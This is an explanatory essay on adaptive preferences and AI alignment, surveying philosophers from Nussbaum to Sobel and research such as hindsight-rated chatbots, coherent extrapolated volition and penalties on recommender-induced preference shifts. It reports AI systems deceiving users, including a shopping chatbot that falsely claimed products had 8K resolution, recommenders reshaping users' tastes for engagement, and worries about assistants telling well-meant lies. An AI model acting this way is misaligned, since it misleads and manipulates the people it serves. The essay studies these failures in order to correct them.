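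Nussbaum judges preferences against her list of central capabilities, the things a person must be able to do or be to flourish. They include being well nourished, healthy, safe from violence and able to plan one's own life. In her view, a society deciding what people are entitled to should disregard a habitual preference for living without one of these, but not an equally habitual preference for having it.

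People are entitled to these opportunities but have no duty to use them. Nussbaum has no reason to correct a monk who sees the value of sexual satisfaction and chooses to forgo it. Similarly, the meal planner's user may eat ribs every night, provided she could eat well if she wanted to. If the nearest fresh vegetables are an hour away, she lacks a capability, but the problem is her surroundings, not her taste. The wife's preference is suspect if she thinks women shouldn't be free to refuse their husbands, but not if she values that freedom and usually chooses to give way.

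In her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, the philosopher Serene Khader considers both what a preference is for and how it formed. On her account, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that are bad for flourishing, and we can expect it to change in better ones. A wife's preference to go hungry so that her husband can eat well would probably meet this description.

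On Khader's account, a liking for sweet ribs probably wouldn't count as adaptive unless the diet was doing serious damage. Even then, it might not meet Khader's expectation that an adaptive preference would change in better surroundings. In the trials of sweet food, adults who ate less of it for months did not come to like sweetness any less. If the user's taste for sugar would persist in better surroundings, the account gives no reason to call it adaptive, although it may still be bad for her.

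Any test that judges preferences by their content depends on someone's view of which goods matter. Nussbaum hopes that people from many cultures will come to agree on her list after reflection. But *What are Adaptive Preferences?* raises the worry that this is circular, because only people with reliable preferences help to draw up the list, and their preferences count as reliable only if they value what is on it.

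### Content with a life that others pity

The circle matters most for people whose lives seem worse to others than to themselves. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued this point on behalf of disabled people, notably in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009). According to *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, she argues that the capability approach treats physical disability as the lack of a basic good such as bodily health. A disabled life could then never be as good as an otherwise similar life without the disability. If a disabled person prefers the life he has, Nussbaum must attribute that preference to coping and disregard it.

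Under such a rule, people conclude that the man in the wheelchair is worse off whether or not he is happy, because they attribute any happiness to adaptation. An AI that learned this reasoning from its training text might keep steering him towards treatments he doesn't want, and take each refusal as further evidence that he has adapted.

Barnes holds that disability is in no way a sub-optimal feature, though she accepts in *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009) that it can be a harm in a restricted sense. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu object that her view doesn't explain their conviction that it is wrong to disable someone. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes says they misconstrue her view and underestimate how hard it is to know what we claim to know about disability.

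Her complaint about adaptive preferences doesn't depend on how that dispute is resolved. Someone can think that losing the use of one's legs is usually bad and still treat this man's account as good evidence about his life, because he has lived both ways and most of the people who pity him haven't.

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* defends the capability approach by separating two claims that critics run together. A preference can be a poor guide to a person's own interests, or it can be a poor guide to what society owes her. Sen's widows, who rarely described themselves as ill, illustrate the difference. Khader points out that a widow who feeds her children before herself may be acting quite rationally, since she cares about them and they may look after her later. Her preference may therefore be a good guide to her interests. But a government that put widowers first because widows complained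 less would still be treating the widows unjustly. (*Disability, rationality, and justice*, which draws the same distinction, calls both kinds of adaptive preference non-autonomous but only the kind that misjudges a person's own interests irrational.)

This distinction is useful for AI because different systems can use the same preference for different purposes. A personal assistant that helps the widow feed her children first respects a reasonable choice. A system that decides where to build clinics shouldn't count her contentment as a reason to build them elsewhere. Similarly, an assistant should accept the man in the wheelchair's statement that he is happy, but a transport authority can't cite his happiness as a reason not to install a lift.

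We can also avoid insulting people by judging their options instead of their choices. *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (Terlazzo, 2016) puts requirements on the options available to a person, not on the one she prefers. On this type of account, two wives could want the same obedient life, but only the one with no money and nowhere else to live would have an adaptive preference.

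An AI could apply such a test more easily than most of the others. It can find out which shops deliver to a street, or whether a woman has her own bank account, without deciding how she ought to live. But someone still has to decide which options a person needs. And a wife with no alternatives might have chosen the same life even with other options.

### Could the person have questioned the change?

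AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann calls the general difficulty the problem of legitimate value change. People's values can be changed, and some of the changes an AI might cause would be welcome, so developers can't forbid all of them. One plausible criterion is whether the person could notice the change, question it and turn back. A man who joins a choir and gradually comes to love Bach meets this criterion because he could have left after any rehearsal. A cult that cuts a recruit off from her friends and punishes doubt takes away her chance to question the change or turn back.

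The criterion is more useful when applied to adults' present circumstances than to childhood. No toddler can question her family's cooking, whether it is ribs or lentils, so everyone's early tastes fail it equally. The meal planner's user can question her taste today, and her assistant can make this easier or harder. The wife can't safely question her preference if her husband would throw her out for it. The man in the wheelchair couldn't reverse his accident, but nobody stopped him from staying angry about it.

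A person's later endorsement of a change is not enough to make the change legitimate. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues use the case of Bob, who endorses his change after the AI turns him into a conspiracy theorist, to show how little we can infer from people's evaluations alone.

They compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. A nudge energises her, and she then wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even when she is later tired and objects. If the trainer leaves her alone, she becomes tired again. Diana's case has the same formal structure as Bob's and that of the child's swimming lessons.

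Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but not Bob. If they are right, any general rule that chooses actions from the structure of the model alone will be wrong in one of the two cases, because the cases are formally identical and the rule must recommend the same action in both.

The obvious objection is that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as that exercise is good for Diana and that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on such omissions. But they think developers will find it very hard to elicit and represent everything relevant, and that systems could well learn similar scores for cases about which we have opposite intuitions. Developers could write a special rule for each of these two stories, but not for every situation that a social media feed or a general assistant will have to handle.

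Even Diana's case is not clear-cut. She may have good reason to want an evening on the couch, and a trainer that always favored what she wants when she feels energetic would be paternalistic. To decide, we would need to know things like how often she exercises and what she says about exercise on an ordinary day.

### Do easily satisfied wants benefit anyone?

An AI scored on how many wants it satisfies could raise its score indefinitely by giving people new wants and then satisfying them. The philosopher Christoph Fehige argued in 1998 that satisfying wants created in this way is worth nothing. In his example, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman called Kate a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red. Her new wish has come true, but we haven't done her any good.

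Fehige argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference, and only frustrated preferences make the world worse. He calls this view antifrustrationism. On this view, we should satisfy the preferences people have, but we gain nothing by creating extra ones to satisfy.

In Bob's case, this removes the reward for converting him, because satisfying the preference that the AI created no longer counts. Only his objection to the first exposure is left in the calculation, so leaving him alone scores better. The same reasoning favours leaving Diana on the couch, unless she already wants to be fit and the model has left that out.

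As a test for distortion, though, antifrustrationism has the unwelcome consequence that losing a frustrated desire is an improvement, since it holds that only frustration is bad. On this view, the fox was better off once he stopped wanting the grapes, and an AI could help an unhappy wife by removing her wish for independence, as long as she had no further wish to keep it. Fehige's view gives developers a reason not to create wants, but also a reason to help people adapt to deprivation, which is what worried Elster and Sen.

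The view is hard to accept more generally, because it implies that teaching a child to love poetry doesn't benefit her unless this serves some other preference of hers, and that a world in which nobody wants anything couldn't be improved. Developers can still use part of it without accepting the whole view. They can refuse to count satisfying a want as a benefit when their own system created the want, unless they have a separate reason to think the person is better off for having it. Diana's health would be such a reason.

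### Does debunking prove too much?

Some philosophers try to discredit values by explaining where they came from, without first deciding what is good for people. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines the version of this argument that appeals to evolution. It adapts a thought experiment in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe this. Your belief could still be true, but you are no longer justified in holding it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

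The objection to preference matching has much the same form as an evolutionary debunking argument. A debunker argues that because natural selection shaped one of our values and doesn't track moral truth, we aren't justified in holding that value. In the objection, a bad environment takes the place of natural selection.

The argument risks discrediting all our values. Natural selection presumably influenced most of them, including how much we care about our children. If that influence discredits our values, it also discredits the ones we would use to choose replacements. Dale and Saad point out that telling an AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, wouldn't avoid this problem, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgment. They consider such global arguments the least plausible kind. When an argument would overturn so many of our beliefs at once, it may be more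 reasonable to reject the argument than the beliefs.

Local arguments are more promising because they target a particular value, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than animals, and leave us other values to reason from. But an AI might apply them too broadly. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that learns to discount our bias towards our own species because it stems from tribal instincts. It might then discard our beliefs about the importance of friends and family, which also stem from tribal instincts but may well be justified.

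Debunking also works badly on tastes. Dale and Saad observe that nobody can debunk the rules of etiquette by explaining their origins, because people's attitudes determine what the rules are. How much the meal planner's user enjoys ribs is similar, since her childhood can't have led her taste away from the truth if there was no true taste. But it could have given her false beliefs about how much salt is safe or whether lentils make a filling dinner, and those can be debunked.

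The wife's belief that women ought to obey is a better target, at least for people who think a whole community can be wrong about such things. Her community would have taught it to her whether or not it was true. The strangers who pity the man in the wheelchair may be in a similar position, if they learned to see disability as a tragedy before they met anyone who lived with it.

An argument from a preference's origins is therefore selective enough to be useful if the preference depends on a belief that could be wrong and there is a specific reason to think the person would have acquired that belief even if it were wrong. The argument then shows that the belief needs other support, which the person may in some cases be able to supply.

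### Who judges the environment?

Anyone who calls an environment poor is using standards shaped by their own environment. A nutritionist who disapproves of the ribs learned her standards from her parents and teachers, and the company staff who decide what "helpful" means learned theirs somewhere too. If this disqualified them from judging, we would need someone else to assess their upbringing, then another person to assess that person's upbringing, and so on without end.

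This regress rules out a perfectly neutral judge, but some judgments are still better supported than others. The nutritionist's claim that too much salt raises blood pressure rests on measurements that researchers from very different food cultures can repeat, while her dislike of sticky sauces has no such support. An AI company would therefore have better reason to rely on the measurements than to adopt her taste in food.

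The economist Robert Sugden doubts that planners should correct people's choices at all. Behavioural economists often assume that people have consistent true preferences beneath their mistakes, and that a planner could recover and satisfy these preferences. In a 2016 paper with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, Sugden argued that psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner rational agent. Consider someone who takes cake when the cafeteria displays cake at the front and fruit when it displays fruit there. He may just feel more like eating whichever one catches his eye, which needn't involve any bad reasoning. In that case, he has no hidden preference for a planner to recover. If a planner moves the fruit forward and says that he really wants fruit, she is substituting her judgment for his.

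In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposed judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they turn out to want. An assistant that followed this approach would offer the meal planner's user more dishes and leave the choice to her. His argument is strong against planners who claim to know people's true preferences, but weaker against a doctor who says a diet is damaging someone's kidneys, because she makes no such claim. It also does little to help a wife whose husband makes her choices, since an assistant that deferred to her instructions would in effect be deferring to him.

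To cope with biased judges, Dale and Saad suggest giving power to a group of AIs with very different outlooks and letting the group act only when most or all of its members agree. An argument that misled one member would then be unlikely to mislead enough others for the group to act. In their illustration, three copies of GPT-4 take on different moral and empirical views and vote on whether to kill a hypothetical person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. A single vote against would prevent the killing. They propose this as a test and report no results. Copies of one model learned from the same text, so they might share the errors that matter here, such as errors about what disabled people's lives are like.

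They also argue that AIs should err on the side of changing their values too little in response to debunking arguments. A powerful AI that wrongly changed its values could do irreversible harm, whereas people could later correct one that wrongly kept them. This caution is sensible for a system that could threaten civilisation, but less convincing for a personal assistant, where it leaves the user under the influence of her existing surroundings.

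### Where the tests agree

The three cases leave out many of the facts needed to judge whether a preference is suspect. The table lists facts that would be reasons to doubt each person's preference.

| Test | Liking sweet, salty food | Wanting to obey a husband | Contentment in a wheelchair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covert influence (Colburn) | She likes it only because she doesn't see why | She believes in obedience only because she doesn't see that she had no alternative | He is content only because he hides his loss from himself |
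| Capabilities (Nussbaum) | She doesn't think people need to be able to eat well | She doesn't think women need to be free to refuse | Disputed: Barnes thinks Nussbaum must reject his view of his life |
| Flourishing (Khader) | It seriously harms her, and she would probably change in better conditions | Her basic needs go unmet, and she would probably change in better conditions | He is doing badly, and he would probably change in better conditions |
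| Options (Terlazzo) | She had little else to choose from | She has no money and nowhere to go | He lacks decent options, such as accessible work and transport |
| Room to question the change | She can't try other food or talk about it freely | Her husband punishes doubt | Other people control what he hears and says about his condition |

When several of these conditions occur together, as they often do, the tests all give the same result, that the preference is distorted. Suppose the wife goes hungry, has no money of her own, risks a beating if she complains, thinks no woman should be free to refuse her husband, and would abandon that belief if she understood how she came to hold it. Her wish to obey then fails the tests of process, content, options and legitimate change. Even Sugden, who is wary of planners, could object to how few opportunities she has.

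They also largely agree that the man in the wheelchair has a preference that is different from most people's but not distorted, provided that he has decent options, speaks openly about what he lost and is doing well by his own account. In that case, nothing about how he formed the preference or how it has affected him suggests distortion. Only the strict reading of Nussbaum that Barnes attacks would class it as distorted, and *What are Adaptive Preferences?* argues that capability theorists needn't accept that reading.

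The tests give different results for the meal planner's user. Her childhood options may have been poor, and she couldn't question them at the time. But she can explain her taste, she can now buy other food, and the taste may not fade even if she does. If her diet is making her ill, that is a good reason to worry about the diet, regardless of how she acquired the taste.

Her assistant's record of scores wouldn't settle any of this. A record of the wife's instructions wouldn't either, because a woman who had her own income, knew she could leave and chose the same life could give identical instructions.

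## Can preferences be corrected before an AI is aligned with them?

Defenders of preference matching can accept much of the objection and still keep their view, because a record of dinner scores is crude evidence of what someone prefers. They can say that an AI should match the preferences its user would have if she knew the relevant facts, had tried the alternatives and wasn't tired or hungry when she answered. If a critic can name something wrong with her preference for ribs, such as a false belief about salt, the AI can correct for that and match the preference she would have otherwise. A critic who can't name a flaw perhaps just dislikes her taste. She remains the authority on her own life in both cases, and nobody has to impose a list of what is good for her.

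This is probably the best reply defenders of preference matching have. It works only if the question of what she would prefer has a definite answer and an AI could find it.

### What would she want if she knew more?

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Brandt thought this would weaken some of the desires that worry critics of preference matching, such as those that rest on false beliefs and exaggerated wants left over from early deprivation. A woman who hoards sweets because she never had enough as a child might feel the urge fade as she reminds herself that her cupboard is full. But any desire that survives is rational by Brandt's definition, however the person acquired it.

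Harsanyi gave a similar account in 1982, based on what a person would prefer if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind. Such accounts face a problem because being fully informed changes what a person needs. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would already know the time and so wouldn't want to look it up.

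In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and homesick and longs for milk, which reminds him of home. He doesn't realise he is dehydrated and milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of such theories to the intuitions that a person's good must have some link to what motivates her and that it shouldn't depend on motives that come from misunderstanding the facts.

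### Can one person compare all her possible lives?

The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that even an informed version of a person couldn't fairly compare the lives open to her. His reasoning, as crazy88 and a co-author explain in a post on the forum LessWrong, is that we can judge some lives only by living them, and living one can make it impossible to experience another without bias. To compare a childhood of lentils with her own, the meal planner's user would have to live that childhood as a girl who had never tasted glazed ribs.

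Sobel considered letting the informed self live each life in turn, with amnesia in between, and then recover all her memories. But she would then judge the lentil childhood with an outlook very different from that of the girl who lived it, and the process might drive her mad. Her informed views would also change over time, so her informed selves at thirty and at sixty might give conflicting advice. Finally, a self used to perfect knowledge might see her ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related worry that the limitations these theories remove help shape our capacity to value things.

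Rosati (1995), who named these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, doubts that such an adviser has authority over the person she advises. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what she cares about. An adviser who has lived as both a monk and a chef may have become so different from the user that the user has little reason to care what the adviser thinks of ribs. Rosati also objects that these accounts identify a person with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that we can count a person's ideals among her motives. Her wish to become someone who enjoys plain food would then help determine what her adviser recommends.

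J. David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that the same facts can move a person in different ways depending on how she pictures them. This is the most practical objection for anyone building an assistant. The user could learn about salt from a table of risks, a film of heart surgery or her grandmother's account of a stroke, and each might leave her with a different preference. All three could be accurate, so requiring her to know the facts doesn't settle which preference is the informed one.

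These objections are strongest against the claim that a person's good is, by definition, whatever her informed self would want, since a definition must give the right answer in every case. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, a method for discovering what is good for someone only has to be accurate enough. An assistant planning next month's dinners can tell its user how much salt is in the glaze without comparing every childhood she could have had, although it still has to choose how to tell her.

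### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this idea for all of humanity, called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He defined CEV as what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. A machine would act on these wishes where they converge. He intended CEV as a starting point for a superintelligent AI, which would work out the wishes itself.

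The condition about growing up together is unusual because it corrects people's upbringing as well as their knowledge. The machine would estimate what the user would like if she had grown up among people who ate lentils as well as people who ate ribs. But the designers would have to specify this imaginary childhood, and a different one could produce a different menu, so their choice would influence her dinners much as the local shop did.

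A comment on crazy88's post describes how the calculation might work. The AI builds a model that predicts a person's decisions, separates her values from her beliefs, replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. If she reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water, the corrected model chooses water. Her thirst and her mistake are easy to tell apart here. Her liking for ribs is harder to separate into values and beliefs, because it may combine enjoyment, memories of family lunches and a belief that vegetables don't fill people up. The comment also acknowledges that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy and that extracting coherent advice from it is hard. Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish a person's values from her errors.

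One way to handle conflicting versions of a person is to simulate many of them, developing along different paths, and let them vote and trade like members of a parliament. This avoids the amnesia, and voting combines their conflicting advice. But no member would have lived every life, and the result would depend on which versions were included. For example, the parliament would probably vote for ribs if most of its members had grown up near the sweet shop.

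CEV is also hard to check, because nobody can observe what idealised humanity would want. Kazeev and Phan prefer to require accuracy and competence directly, because CEV presupposes both and developers can test them today. They also worry that a machine following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity would approve. A defender could say that such deception would be acceptable if the conclusion were right, but the people being deceived could not check whether it was.

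### Russell's reply

Russell's machine learns about its user's preferences from her behaviour, so it doesn't need to compute an ideal self. Those preferences cover her health at sixty as well as tonight's dessert, so a midnight craving may reveal little about them. In *Human Compatible*, Russell discusses a woman who says she wants to want less cake. He argues that she already prefers a future with less cake but has trouble acting on that preference. A machine that had learned this would help her act on it.

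Suppose the meal assistant considers two hypotheses equally likely. Either its user prefers a life with dessert every night, or she prefers a life with less dessert but gives in when tired. To use invented numbers, suppose the assistant expects her to order dessert on 90% of evenings under the first hypothesis and 80% under the second. One order then raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to only 53%. Suppose the assistant also expects her to ask for help cutting down in 5% of weeks under the first hypothesis and 40% under the second. One such request then lowers the probability of the first to 12%, and it would take about 18 more orders to bring it back to 53%.

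The result depends on how often the designers assume people give in to cravings. If they assume that someone who wants less dessert orders it only 10% of the time, one order cancels out the request and the probability returns to 53%. A machine can therefore take second-order preferences into account and still satisfy cravings because its model of human error is wrong.

Russell also considers people's preferences about how their preferences should change. For example, someone may trust the changes that come from travelling, debating different moral traditions or thinking alone, even though she can't predict them. An assistant could respect these preferences by suggesting new food when its user travels, without pushing her towards a particular taste.

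This is a good reply to the objection that an AI that matches people's preferences must serve their cravings. It doesn't help with a woman who loves eating ribs at midnight and is equally happy about it on Sunday morning, because the evidence is so consistent that the machine has little uncertainty about her preferences.

### Rating advice after its consequences

Several practical corrections need no theory of an ideal self. One is to ask people to rate advice after they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a way of doing this called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In ordinary RLHF, a rater has to predict whether advice will work, and the advice itself can influence the prediction. A chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by raising false hopes. The researchers compare two ways of valuing a conversation:

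foresight value = E[EU(s; θ)], where s follows the person's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = E[EU(s; θ)], where s follows the beliefs of a separate simulator

Here, s is the state of the world, θ is the person's preferences, and EU is the expected utility of what follows. If developers keep the chatbot's claims out of the simulator, the chatbot can't improve its hindsight value by exaggerating, even if the simulator is wrong about the world.

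Researchers trained shopping chatbots that could see product details hidden from the customer. A larger language model played the customers, who chose whether to buy and then compared the service from two chatbots. Some comparisons came immediately after the decision, and others came after the customer had learned whether the product met her requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. As the chatbots trained on the immediate comparisons, customers' satisfaction rose but their actual results got worse. In one case, the chatbot falsely said that two products had 8K resolution.

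The researchers then tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how cheap it was. The improvements were large, with almost no loss of immediate satisfaction. But the experiment covered only ten scenarios with replies prepared in advance, and the training ratings came from simulated customers.

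The researchers also told participants what to look for. Participants' upbringing had not taught them to prefer 8K television, so the study tests a correction for ignorance, not for distorted taste. The formulas also correct only for ignorance, since θ is the same in both.

Suppose the meal assistant's user values ten years of ribs at 9 and ten years of lentils at 4, and counts serious illness as a loss of 10. If she thinks the ribs carry a 10% risk of illness and the lentils none, the ribs are worth 8 to her. If hindsight from a reliable simulation corrects her estimate of the risk to 60% without changing her values, the ribs are worth 3 and she prefers lentils. But if she counts illness as a loss of only 5, the ribs are still worth 6 at that risk, and she keeps choosing them.

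A company could instead reward the assistant for improving her measured health, whether or not she likes the result. Kazeev and Phan favour judging AI by outcomes where possible, but they warn that this can reward well-meant lies. For example, an assistant might tell her that lentils cure tiredness because the claim gets her to eat them. They therefore rule out dishonesty, however good the outcome.

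### Asking again later

No simulation can reliably tell someone how bored she will be in a few months with something she likes now. A company could ask her again later and give those ratings more weight in training. The four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots showed that waiting can matter, because the advantage of warmth shrank over the trial, but the researchers did not train a chatbot on the later ratings.

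A simpler method is to see whether people come back. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) mentions a proposal to judge a recommender by the probability that a user returns rather than by time spent on the platform, which may reflect impulse. The meal assistant could check whether its user asks for a dish again the following week and ignore whether she finished it. This would filter out a dessert she ordered when tired and regretted the next day. It would work poorly for habits and addictions, since smokers go back for more cigarettes.

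The assistant can learn from later ratings of a dish only if it keeps serving it. Suppose the user gives lentil soup a 4 at first and half a point more each time she has it again, while her score for ribs starts at 9 and falls by a tenth of a point each time. The soup overtakes the ribs on the ninth repeat of each. An assistant that stopped serving any dish that scored below 5 would never discover this. The user might agree to the experiment if she knew why the assistant kept serving the soup, but she would have to eat several dinners she didn't enjoy.

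Kanwal and Tran's condition of reflective endorsement requires that a person, looking back on the whole course of events with the preferences she has at the end, isn't too dissatisfied. This would count against an assistant that gave her ten pleasant years and then kidney disease. But the assistant may have shaped her final preferences. Bob, for example, would easily meet the condition once converted to conspiracy theories. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine this condition with other limits on influence.

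### Asking people what they want to want

An assistant can ask its user which preferences she wants to have. For example, it could ask her on Sunday, when she isn't hungry, how often she wants to want dessert, then hold her to her answer unless she cancels it a day in advance. The closest test of this idea is the experiment in which smartphone users successfully limited their own screen time.

Kanwal and Tran turn the conflict between wants and longer-term goals into a constraint, which they call inner coherence:

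D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … + γᵀD_T ≤ ε

D is the disagreement between the layers of a person's preferences at each step, γ sets the weight given to later conflict, and ε is the most conflict the AI may allow. Suppose the user would choose ribs 90% of the time if she followed only her cravings, and 10% of the time if she followed only her health goals. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the suggested measures of disagreement, runs from 0 to 1 and would be 0.53 here.

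The disagreement would fall to zero if Alice came to crave ribs only 10% of the time, but also if an assistant persuaded her to stop caring about her health. The assistant that soothed her worries about her health did almost exactly this. The constraint therefore needs a rule about whether first-order or second-order preferences may change. Giving priority to second-order preferences would help Alice, but not the wife whose upbringing taught her to want to be obedient.

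### Deliberation before rating

Raters usually compare replies quickly and alone. Developers could instead give them information and time for discussion before they choose, as in deliberative polling, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed. In 2019 he and his colleagues gathered about 500 American voters for a long weekend of balanced briefing papers, moderated small-group discussions, and questions to experts. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. This shows that deliberation can change what people say they want from government, but not that the new opinions are better or that an AI trained on them would behave better.

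For the meal assistant, raters could cook from both dinner plans for a week, read about salt and talk to people who grew up with different food. This would be much slower and more expensive than clicking on the better reply. It would help only if the group contained people who disagreed, since raters from one town might just become more confident in the tastes they already shared.

A less demanding version is to ask someone what she would prefer if one of her beliefs turned out to be false. The assistant could ask whether she would still choose her breakfast cereal if it were a third sugar. Kazeev and Phan consider this a partial improvement on ordinary feedback, because her existing beliefs can still affect her answer. They would test factual accuracy against the world. That would be a better way to check the cereal's sugar content, which is on the label, but it can't settle whether she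 should enjoy the cereal.

### Penalties for changing people's preferences

The corrections so far are meant to improve the preferences an AI learns. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to stop the AI from making those preferences worse. The method trains a model of how users' preferences change, using records of what they saw and chose. Before releasing a new recommender, a company can run it on this model to estimate how it would change users' preferences.

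To decide which changes to discourage, the researchers chose two baselines that they considered fairly safe. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences she would develop if the recommendations were random, which they use as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They then trained the recommender to maximise

r(now) + ν₁ · r(initial) + ν₂ · r(random)

Each r scores the same item by a different set of preferences, and the weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the baselines count. A recommender that changes its user's tastes and then satisfies them scores well on the first term but badly on the others.

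They tested this on simulated users, who tended to adopt whatever preferences were easiest to satisfy. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, which gave the recommender an incentive to shift users towards those tastes.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
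| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, recommenders that planned further ahead got more engagement but gave users things their earlier selves wouldn't have wanted. The penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by 30%, which many companies would refuse to accept, although Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight. The penalised recommender got the highest sum, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because it was trained to maximise that sum.

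A real company can't see its users' preferences and would have to estimate them. When the researchers trained the recommenders entirely on their learned model, the penalty still helped, with a sum of 15.52 for the penalised recommender and 3.36 for the unpenalised one. When they also used the learned model to grade the results, it ranked the two correctly but badly understated how much worse the unpenalised one was, giving it 7.17, more than twice the true figure.

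The experiment included no real users, and the researchers had designed the setting to reward manipulation. A later version of the idea, the natural shifts objective in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, can still lead to unwanted influence.

For the meal assistant, suppose ribs score 9 by the user's current and initial preferences, and 6 by the preferences she would develop on random dinners. Lentils score 4 by the first two and 7 by the third. With equal weights, ribs total 24 and lentils 15. If ν₁ stays at 1, lentils score higher only when ν₂ is above 10. The penalty would stop the assistant from narrowing her tastes further, but it would also preserve her existing tastes. Random dinners would at least introduce her to lentils, if the assistant drew them from more than her local shop's stock.

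### What survives correction

The table applies each correction to four preferences the user might have. No study has tested the methods on such a person, so the entries are judgements about how they work.

| Correction | She thinks a sugary cereal is healthy | She orders dessert when tired and regrets it | She knows the facts and loves ribs | She believes a proper dinner must include meat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
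| Ratings in hindsight | Corrects it if the simulation covers her health | Corrects it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Ratings repeated over weeks | Corrects it only if she feels the effects | Usually corrects it | May change it if she also tries other food | Leaves it |
| Asking what she wants to want | Leaves it | Corrects it | Leaves it unless she wants other tastes | Leaves it unless she already has doubts |
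| Deliberation before rating | Corrects it | Often corrects it | Usually leaves it | May change it if others disagree |
| Penalty on preference shifts | Leaves it | Leaves it | Protects it | Protects it |

The corrections work best on ignorance and impulse, which may cause much of what goes wrong with people's diets, feeds and purchases. They seldom change a taste that the user would endorse on reflection. If she has eaten good lentils for months, understands the risks and still wants ribs, a defender of preference matching will say that the assistant should serve them. This seems right for a taste, since acquiring it in childhood doesn't by itself count against it.

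Norms are harder to correct because people judge a norm by their other beliefs, which may come from the same upbringing. Learning that divorced women elsewhere live well could change the mind of a wife who obeys out of fear of poverty, but not of one who thinks that leaving would be wrong. The second wife might study the facts, imagine the consequences, sleep on it and conclude that she still wants to have the preferences her parents taught her. An AI that used every correction in the table could then match her preference with more confidence than before.

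The defender can answer that everyone's reflection, including the critic's, starts from an upbringing. If the wife has heard other views from people she respects, has her own money and could safely leave, she has done as much as anyone can to test her belief. That is a good answer, but these conditions are part of her surroundings, and an AI can't provide them by estimating her preferences more carefully.

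## What could an AI be aligned to other than preferences?

Some preferences, such as a wife's considered wish to obey her husband, remain after every correction. Several groups of researchers would therefore use preferences only as evidence about something else, not as the target of alignment.

| Proposal | Target | Who sets it | State of the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Norms for the AI's role | The people it affects, by negotiation | Current training partly does this |
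| Kazeev and Phan | Competence, within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness | Developers, evaluators and auditors | A position paper |
| Kanwal and Tran | Well-being, with limits on how the AI may change preferences | Designers, who choose the limits | A mathematical sketch |
| *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* | The values people judge wisest in a given situation | The public, through interviews and votes | A trial with 500 people, but no trained model |

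### Why more data wouldn't help

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) objects to fitting an AI to observed human behaviour, especially when developers do it before release, as in RLHF. Its reasons come from survey statistics. Suppose the company behind the meal assistant pays 10,000 people to score dinners. People who take up paid rating may differ from the assistant's future users, and some raters will skip questions about their weight. A score out of ten may not capture what the company means by a good dinner. If the company doesn't record which shops the raters grew up near, it may attribute a taste to age or sex when it came from the shops.

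A larger survey reduces random sampling error but not these errors, so even ten million raters would give the company a very precise estimate of the wrong thing.

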